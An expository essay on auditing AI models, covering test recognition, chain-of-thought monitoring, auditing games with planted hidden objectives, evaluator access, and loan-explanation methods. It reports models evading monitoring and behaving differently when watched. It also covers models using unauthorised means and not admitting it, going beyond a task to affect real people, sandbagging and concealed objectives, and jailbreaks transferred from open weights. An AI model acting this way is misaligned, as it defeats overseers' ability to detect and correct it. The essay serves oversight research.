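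The rule of three also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. The loan network does, because it computes the same score from the same numbers wherever they come from. A language model might behave differently, because the text of a test may show that it is a test, for example when the company in it is obviously invented.

Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and never fails one that it recognises. Only the remaining tenth provides evidence about ordinary use, so 10,000 tests without a failure count as only 1,000. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If the model recognises a share q of n tests, the limit is 3/(n × (1 − q)), which grows without bound as q approaches 1. An auditor who sees only outputs doesn't know q and so can't calculate this limit.

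The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. In December 2026, it published evidence from its tests that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model's activations sometimes represented the situation as a test, but the model did not mention this in its text.

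Audits before release can't cover everything, so developers also monitor models in use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is often a second language model that reviews the actions, the chain of thought, or both, of an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself).

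OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that read a model's chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. It also found that longer reasoning made models easier to monitor, and that most of the leading reasoning models it examined were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other methods and warned that it might be fragile.

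The method is fragile partly because it depends on models having to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

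AISI had expected some of this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to map how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation might deteriorate. In its tests of new models, AISI then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

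A chain of thought may omit important information even when a monitor can read all of it. In AISI's tests of whether models would complete tasks by unauthorised means, every model tried to. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

Being harder to monitor does not make a model more dangerous, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that models may be getting safer at the same time. But the two trends are hard to tell apart. If a monitor flagged ten incidents last year and five this year, the model may be misbehaving half as often, or it may be misbehaving just as often while the monitor catches half as large a share of incidents. To find out which, the developer needs evidence from a source other than the monitor.

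### What the weights and the records add

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model, partly because white-box access makes searching for failures much faster. An auditor with the weights can use the same calculus as the training program to find how changing each input would affect the output, and then adjust the inputs towards a failure.

In the toy loan network, both neurons are active for the woman who was turned down. An extra 10,000 euros of income changes her score by 1.5 × 0.5 − 2.0 × 0.8 = −0.85, and an extra 10,000 euros of debt changes it by 1.5 × (−0.2) − 2.0 × 0.3 = −0.9. The first result shows the fault, because more income should not lower her score. An auditor who could only query the network would have to vary one input at a time to find these effects. That is easy with two inputs, but for a picture with a million pixel values, working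 out a single step takes about a million queries. The auditor would also need to see the score itself, which requires grey-box access.

Some attacks on closed models start as white-box attacks on open ones. The attacker uses an open model's weights to develop a prompt, then tries it on the closed model. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 worked this way. Attacks that use the weights tend to produce prompts that look like gibberish, which a person writing test questions would be very unlikely to think of.

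Auditors with white-box access can alter a model's activations directly, as well as its inputs, to see whether it starts to misbehave. This makes it easier to find some failures that only a very contrived prompt would trigger. If the model still behaves well, its developer has better grounds for confidence in its worst-case behaviour than a set of clean prompts can give. However, the altered activations may be ones that no real input would produce.

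White-box access can also yield evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. An auditor who can see the activations can train a small classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't be adapting to them. Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than examples, though a better classifier might still succeed.

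An auditor who is allowed to train the model a little more can also test whether a harmful ability is gone or only suppressed. Developers use additional training to suppress such abilities, but researchers have shown that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that suppression. This test matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and for models that customers may retrain.

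The case for outside-the-box access is less technical. A company's records can help an auditor decide what to test. If the people who rated a chatbot's answers during training all came from one social group, for example, the auditor knows which biases to check for. Internal test results save auditors from repeating work, and the developer's code saves them weeks of setup. Training data can contain problems that nobody would discover by questioning the model. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful material and images of child sexual abuse that others had overlooked. Records also help hold a developer accountable, because they show what it knew and which alternatives it rejected.

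Developers object that auditors might leak the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have dealt with similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules backed by law. AI auditors could work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, or develop their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Remote access is harder to arrange, since some internal quantities would let a determined auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

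### Four teams and a planted objective

Casper and colleagues based their argument mostly on what each kind of access makes possible. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how auditors with different kinds of access perform on the same model. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams, who knew nothing about the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model.

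The objective concerned reward models. A reward model is a network that imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained the chatbot on fake articles and memos describing all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, as well as new ones described in a prompt. This suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just a list of habits. Further training taught it to hide the objective when questioned.

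To succeed, a team had to trace the chatbot's odd behaviour to the reward models' supposed errors and identify more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature, found by one researcher | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Autoencoder features, and replies whose opening words the team wrote | 31 |
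| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | Replies whose opening words the team wrote, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find the objective | More than 70 |

The first researcher to succeed gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which autoencoder features became active. One of these features led the researcher to the fake documents, which made up only 0.01% of the 4.5 million text sequences the teams received. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors.

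Teams 1 to 3 all had the weights, but Team 3 never used them. It questioned the model exactly as an outsider could and noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study, so it knew what to search for in the training data. A coincidence involving an invented name led it to the documents slightly sooner. Access to the training data therefore distinguished the three successful teams from Team 4. Even Team 1's shortcut did not need the autoencoder, since an ordinary search for texts with a similar meaning would have found the same documents. In other cases, however, autoencoders did better than such searches.

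Team 4 also could not rule out that someone had simply trained the model to show each odd habit separately. The other teams could, because they were able to check the training conversations and see that they did not contain examples of all the habits.

The game probably exaggerates the value of data, because the fake documents describe the model's flaw in plain words and a real developer's data is unlikely to be so explicit. There were also only four teams, and they differed in size and experience. Team 4 could in principle have won, because the model would list all 52 errors if asked directly about the invented Oxford study, but nobody on the team had a reason to ask about it.

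### Questioning compared with looking inside

Human auditing games are expensive, and people can't replay one once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and tested it on 56 models instead of one. Each model was a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in which they had planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

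The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time.

The three best tools were all black-box tools in which another model wrote a varied batch of prompts and collected the responses. The most successful one gave the audited model unfinished text to continue, without the usual conversation format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the audited model write the user's next message and reached 53.2%, and the third supplied the opening words of the audited model's reply and reached 51.6%. Without the batches of prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat, mainly because the investigator seldom used them or used them badly.

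White-box tools helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On models given the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with them. One tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Many of the altered models confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time following these up.

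The results for particular behaviours were more mixed. In one set of models that opposed AI regulation, chat exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts, a sparse autoencoder in 8, a tool that describes activations in words in 14, and the best black-box tools in 15. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's own researchers. Getting that model to write the user's messages exposed the behaviour almost every time, because it kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

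These figures are a reason not to assume that more access makes a better audit. In one case, the audited model cheated on programming tests, and the autoencoder correctly picked out features for the format of programming-contest problems. The investigator saw these features but asked general questions about puzzles and did not reach the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such tools, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

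The winning tools in this comparison require more cooperation from the developer than a customer normally gets, because a chatbot's ordinary users can't remove the conversation format or write the model's side of the exchange. The investigators also had no training data, although access to it mattered most in the game with four teams. On the hardest models, those trained on example conversations and strongly trained against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

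Black-box access also fared worse when the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. On a capability test, a model that holds back looks just like one that lacks the ability. AISI ran an auditing game in 2025 to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

### Newer tools for reading a model during an audit

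A newer white-box method, which detected Claude Opus 4.6 recognizing tests without saying so, uses two copies of the model being examined. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from only that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in an automated auditing test, agents with this tool did better than agents with other tools and could succeed without the training data.

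If that result holds more widely, outsiders might manage without some of the records that were decisive in the earlier game. But the training directly rewards descriptions only for being useful to the second copy, not for being true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods, and other auditors would have to do the same.

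Single neurons can detect harmful text without extra training. In November 2026 tests by Shone and Dunlap, an AI agent or a simple search chose neurons by looking at which texts activated them and what they added to the output. Trained classifiers usually detected harmful text better than these neurons did, so an auditor who has good examples of a problem should probably train a classifier. Neurons are more attractive when nobody has collected examples, which is common when the auditor doesn't know what the problem is.

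They also let an auditor compare a model before and after retraining, neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap tried this on models with planted backdoors, models that behaved badly in general after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The comparison helped locate the neurons behind the new behaviour and find the behaviour from the weights. It requires the weights of both versions, and the researchers used open-weight models in which someone had created the problem on purpose.

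Shone and Dunlap's results on "unlearning" show how an audit from outside can go wrong. Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Afterwards the model does worse on questions about the subject, so a black-box auditor would record an improvement. But most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which matters a great deal if someone who downloads the model can recover the knowledge.

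### The case for testing from outside

Despite these weaknesses, black-box tests have advantages that would remain even with better interpretability tools. They measure the behaviour of the whole system, including any filters the developer has put around the model, and that behaviour is what affects people. They also work on any model. A financial regulator could send the same applications to a neural network, a points-based scorecard and a product whose design the vendor refuses to disclose, and compare the decisions. Testers do not need to settle what neurons represent or which of several thousand possible circuits is the right one.

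Google took this argument further in 2021. While lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is hard to reconcile with the failure of Team 4, which spent more than 70 hours on queries, while a researcher with the training data and weights needed 90 minutes. But AuditBench supports a weaker version, that good questioning can work better than today's tools for examining a model's internals.

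The limits on black-box testing also apply mainly to tests that find no failure. An auditor who finds a failure can say that the model can fail without assuming that the tests match real use, and others can easily check the finding. In the loan case, the regulator could give the bank two applications that differ only in the applicant's income, 20,000 euros in one and 30,000 in the other, and the bank could run both and see its network reject only the one with the higher income. To show the same failure from the weights, the regulator would first have to persuade the bank that it had interpreted neuron B correctly.

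## Who can examine the leading models

Auditors need access to a model's internals to use white-box methods. The developers of the leading closed models decide who gets that access, how much they can see and for how long.

| Who | What they can usually see of a closed model | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's technical staff | Weights, activations, training data and internal test results, within company rules | The developer |
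| Government institutes | Versions from before release, sometimes with safeguards off, and details of the safeguards | An agreement with the developer |
| Outside evaluators | Anything from a few days of queries to access like an employee's | An agreement with the developer |
| Academics | Mostly what customers see | The developer's terms of service |
| Business customers | Outputs, some settings, and sometimes output probabilities or further training | The developer's terms of service |
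| The public | The finished product and whatever the developer publishes | The developer |

### From the developer's staff to the public

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage its work, and removed some passages before publishing it. Its technical employees could still read them. So could an internal team assigned to criticise the report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. Anthropic said some of the passages would have made misuse easier and others would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. It asked METR and the internal team whether the cuts were appropriate, but made the decision itself.

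Government institutes can get versions of a model that no customer can buy. AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters work and where they are weak. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of unusually deep access, but also notes how little time evaluators get. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

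Business customers have far less access than AISI, but they have sometimes had more than black-box access. OpenAI has let customers see the probability the model assigned to each word of its output and train some models further on their own data. Both are useful to auditors too. But customers can't switch off the safety filters or see the results of the developer's internal tests.

Academics have no separate access to closed models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Such assessments seldom reveal the exact conditions of a developer's own test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

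Public information has also become scarcer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies between editions, so the fall doesn't mean that every developer became more secretive. The weakest areas in 2025 included the effects of models after release and training data, which was decisive in the auditing game with four teams.

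### Three levels of access

Evaluators and developers lack a common vocabulary for describing access to models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. The Code mentions three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level to match each standard, with each level including everything in the levels below it.

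| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, the chain of thought, copies saved during training, versions without training to refuse harmful requests, and filters that evaluators can switch off | Output probabilities, the filters' responses, and further training on the evaluators' own data | Activations, gradients (how each internal number affects the result), and training towards any goal the evaluators choose |
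| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, how its safeguards work, and brief statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods and the settings used when the model runs | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and rules on which employees can reach which systems |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
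| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

The "brief statements" in AL1 can contain very little detail. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This assurance was better than nothing, since a false statement could embarrass OpenAI later, but METR had no way to check it.

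Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could offer AL2 now, because customers have already had parts of it and the remaining security risks look manageable. They also warn that one kind of access seldom replaces another. An evaluator with the complete training data would still struggle to find a backdoor if they could only query the model, and full internal reports would be of little use to one who had only a week to read them.

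One weakness of the proposal is that the Code defines best practice partly by what developers generally accept, so if they all give evaluators little access, the standard stays low. Time is an exception, because the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, more than four times what AISI and Apollo Research had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues could also work only from public accounts of access, and acknowledge that actual practice may differ.

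### How much the developer controls

When developers share non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Brundage and colleagues conclude that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. They also write that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

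Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which grade how far a reader can rely on an audit, whereas Charnock's levels grade what the auditor can see. At AAL-1, the lowest level and the best that current practice achieves, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, would require more non-public information and an examination of the whole company. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know how auditing works but also have an interest in more of it.

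METR's work in 2026 shows how the terms of access vary. For a pilot study in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish. METR vouched in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions. In March, METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) lists among its evidence five passages that the public could not read.

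METR had privileged access but still disagreed with Anthropic. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) found, in the original version of a review it later updated, that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

### What METR saw in the autumn of 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report, covering the models it had in mid-July, and kept a fuller version for internal use. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the claim that models acting against their developer's intentions posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They had only the internal report to work from, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review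 or cut any part of it but did neither. METR made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic commented.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less trust in its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

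The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. The examples didn't change the verdict on overall risk, which rested on the models' limited abilities. They would matter more for a model too capable for that argument to work.

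In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had desks and computers in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic could still cut sensitive details from what the evaluators wrote but could no longer veto their conclusions.

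Three weeks later METR published two results of a high-access assessment of Anthropic. One was the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had the private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

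The other concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. But much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts, who might have interpreted it differently, cannot examine it.

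So deeper access made METR better informed, but not its readers. For the October review, METR saw one document, and Anthropic cut nothing from METR's text. In November METR saw far more, but the public had to accept most of the key evidence without being able to check it.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

That trust depends on who the evaluators are and what they could lose. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

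The essay appeared a month before Anthropic gave up its veto, and METR has criticised Anthropic in public more than once. METR's conduct so far doesn't look like that of a captive auditor. But the point about authority still holds, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away.

Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. An Anthropic speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* stressed that METR had no financial relationship with the company when it reviewed the 2025 report. In September 2026, by contrast, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses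 and governments adopt AI. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would also standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. In some cases, regulators could receive the full report and the public a shortened one. That would help with the November problem, since someone besides METR and Anthropic could then examine the missing evidence.

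### Why developers limit access, and what might change their minds

Developers have three main reasons to keep outsiders away from a model. Someone might steal the weights or use what they learn to cause harm, and competitors might learn trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues take all three seriously, although they consider leaks by evaluators unlikely. Even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct some of the weights. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might also accidentally carry ideas from one to another.

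Testing a model can be dangerous even when the evaluators are honest, as AISI's test of Mythos 5 showed. AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. The incident supports making tests more secure rather than running fewer of them, because the test revealed how the model behaved.

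The usual way to prevent theft is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and have evaluators work remotely or on site. Other industries already use supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file a visitor opens, and access limited to what each person's job requires. A developer can also show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team. These measures take staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as a separate obstacle. No software can make a person forget a competitor's idea, so confidentiality agreements and waiting periods between jobs are probably the best available protection against its reuse.

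Privacy-preserving tools might reduce how much auditors and developers need to trust each other. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer where an auditor's program can run on a developer's model without either side seeing what the other put in. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that could let a developer prove a fact about its model, such as that a published score really came from it, without revealing the weights. Both are still awkward to use at the scale of leading models, because current enclaves need everyone online at once and the computations have to become more efficient. Both also work better for questions an auditor can state in advance than for open-ended searches like the one that succeeded in the four-team game.

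### Whether interpretability concentrates knowledge among owners

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on large general-purpose models, raised the possibility that interpretability would concentrate knowledge among the models' owners. If only the owner can use interpretability tools on a model, better tools widen the gap in knowledge between the owner and everyone else.

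Much of what has happened since then is evidence against this. Developers have published many of their methods, and anyone can apply them to open-weight models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which provides ready-made sparse autoencoders and transcoders for all sizes of its open Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion weights. Neuronpedia, a free website, lets people look up features and test them in a browser, so they don't need hardware to run the models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which the US National Science Foundation backed with $9 million, runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers read and change the activations remotely.

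Outsiders have used this openness to correct the companies' findings, which no outsider could have done with Claude or GPT-6. For example, inneratom-ai corrected Goodfire's count of the neurons a model needs.

Cost limits what these resources can achieve. The largest open model that inneratom-ai measured had 35 billion weights, and Moonshot AI's flagship has 80 times as many. At one byte per weight, holding that model takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, or 35 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, and recording its activations takes more. Google DeepMind had to store about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, some 40,000 times the size of Moonshot AI's model. A university group can use the finished tools but could hardly have made them. Few researchers know how to build such tools, and the developers can pay them more than universities can.

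Outsiders can read how Anthropic detected that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, recognized tests without saying so. They can try the method on an open model, but they can't reproduce the finding on Claude without Anthropic's permission. Public knowledge is therefore mostly about methods and open models, while knowledge about the most capable closed models stays with their owners unless they choose to share it.

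That gap would exist even if nobody could interpret a single neuron, because owners would still have the weights, the training data and the internal test results. In the four-team game, one successful team had the weights but never used them, so much of an owner's advantage today comes from ordinary records. But exclusive access to activations would be worth little if nobody could interpret them, and it becomes worth more as interpretability tools improve. The 2021 warning therefore looks more accurate as a forecast than as a description of the field so far.

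Developers of closed models could narrow the gap without publishing their weights by running outsiders' experiments on their own servers, much as the National Deep Inference Fabric does for open models. They would have to limit or blur any results that could reveal the weights, and outsiders would need to know how much this had affected their findings.

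## How explanations of single decisions are made, and who chooses them

Even when a developer keeps its model closed, a bank that uses the model can give a rejected applicant a reason, because many post-hoc explanation methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. The bank sends the model variations of the application, records the scores and uses them to compute an explanation. The applicant can't do this herself, so she gets whichever explanation the bank sends.

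Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a risk score, only two problems affect that score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 50.

| Applicant's problems | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | Lend |
| Low income only | 30 | Lend |
| Short credit history only | 20 | Lend |
| Both | 80 | Refuse |

One applicant has both a low income and a short history. Low income alone would add 20 points to the base score of 10, and a short history alone would add 10. Together they add 70, so 40 points come from the combination. No fact about the model determines which problem to blame for those 40 points.

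### Three ways to explain one refusal

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, a method that uses Shapley values from game theory. For a person with a low income and a short history, the calculation starts from the score of someone with neither problem and adds the problems one at a time, in each possible order. If low income comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 30, and the short history then raises it to 80. If the short history comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 20, and low income then raises it to 80. SHAP assigns each problem the average of the points it adds in the two orders, which is 40 for low income (20 and 60) and 30 for the short history (50 and 10).

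For a model with M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change in the score when i also takes the applicant's value. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and each case has a share of one half.

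Lundberg and Lee showed that, once someone has decided how to represent a missing input, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The inputs' shares add up to the score (10 + 40 + 30 = 80). A missing input gets no share. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share doesn't fall. Software usually estimates Shapley values because the exact calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs, and 20 inputs already form more than a million sets.

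LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), replaces the model with a simpler one that imitates it near a single case. This stand-in is called a local surrogate. The software generates variations of the applicant, gets the model's score for each, and gives more weight to variations that resemble her. It then looks for the simple model g, usually a short weighted sum, that minimises:

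Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²)

Here f(z) is the real model's score for variation z, D(z) is the distance between that variation and the applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance, and the person running the software can choose it.

The loan example has only four variations to score. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum assigns 40 points to low income and 30 to the short history, the same as the Shapley values. If each repaired problem cuts a variation's weight to a third, the figures are 50 and 40. As the weight concentrates further on the applicant and her nearest variations, they approach 60 and 50.

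A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision, without dividing up the score. With a higher income the applicant would have scored 20, and with a better credit history she would have scored 30. Either would have been enough, so the lender can truthfully write "You would have been accepted if your income had been higher" or write the same about her credit history.

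Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Explanations to Society*, point out that someone refused a loan has two questions: why it happened, and what would have changed it. An answer to one can mislead the applicant about the other. If she took the Shapley value of 30 for her short history as the number of points a longer history would save her, she would expect a score of 50, right at the limit. The model would actually give her a score of 30.

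### Why the methods disagree

The choice of comparison can change an attribution. The Shapley values of 40 and 30 compare the applicant with someone who has neither problem. SHAP normally fills in missing inputs with values from a reference group, which someone has to choose. Suppose the lender compares her with other low-income applicants who all have long credit histories. They score 30 and differ from her only in credit history, so SHAP attributes all 50 points of the difference to her history.

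| Method and setting | Low income | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with people who have neither problem | 40 | 30 |
| Shapley values, compared with low-income people with long histories | 0 | 50 |
| Shapley values, compared with better-paid people with short histories | 60 | 0 |
| LIME, all variations weighted equally | 40 | 30 |
| LIME, weight falling to a third with each repair | 50 | 40 |

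Every row describes the same applicant and the same model. *GRANITE* (2026), a method for finding cases where explanations agree, traces disagreement to how a method fills in missing features and how it credits interactions between features, the two choices that vary in this table. The Shapley values in the first row split the 40 points from the combination equally between the problems. The more LIME's weights concentrate on the applicant, the closer LIME comes to attributing all 40 points to each problem, so its figures can add up to more than the score.

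The methods often disagree on real data too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). The paper argues that many such disagreements are unsurprising because the methods measure different quantities. This is a fair defence of the methods, and the table supports it. However, a bank whose letter gives "low income" as the main reason seldom explains which quantity it measured.

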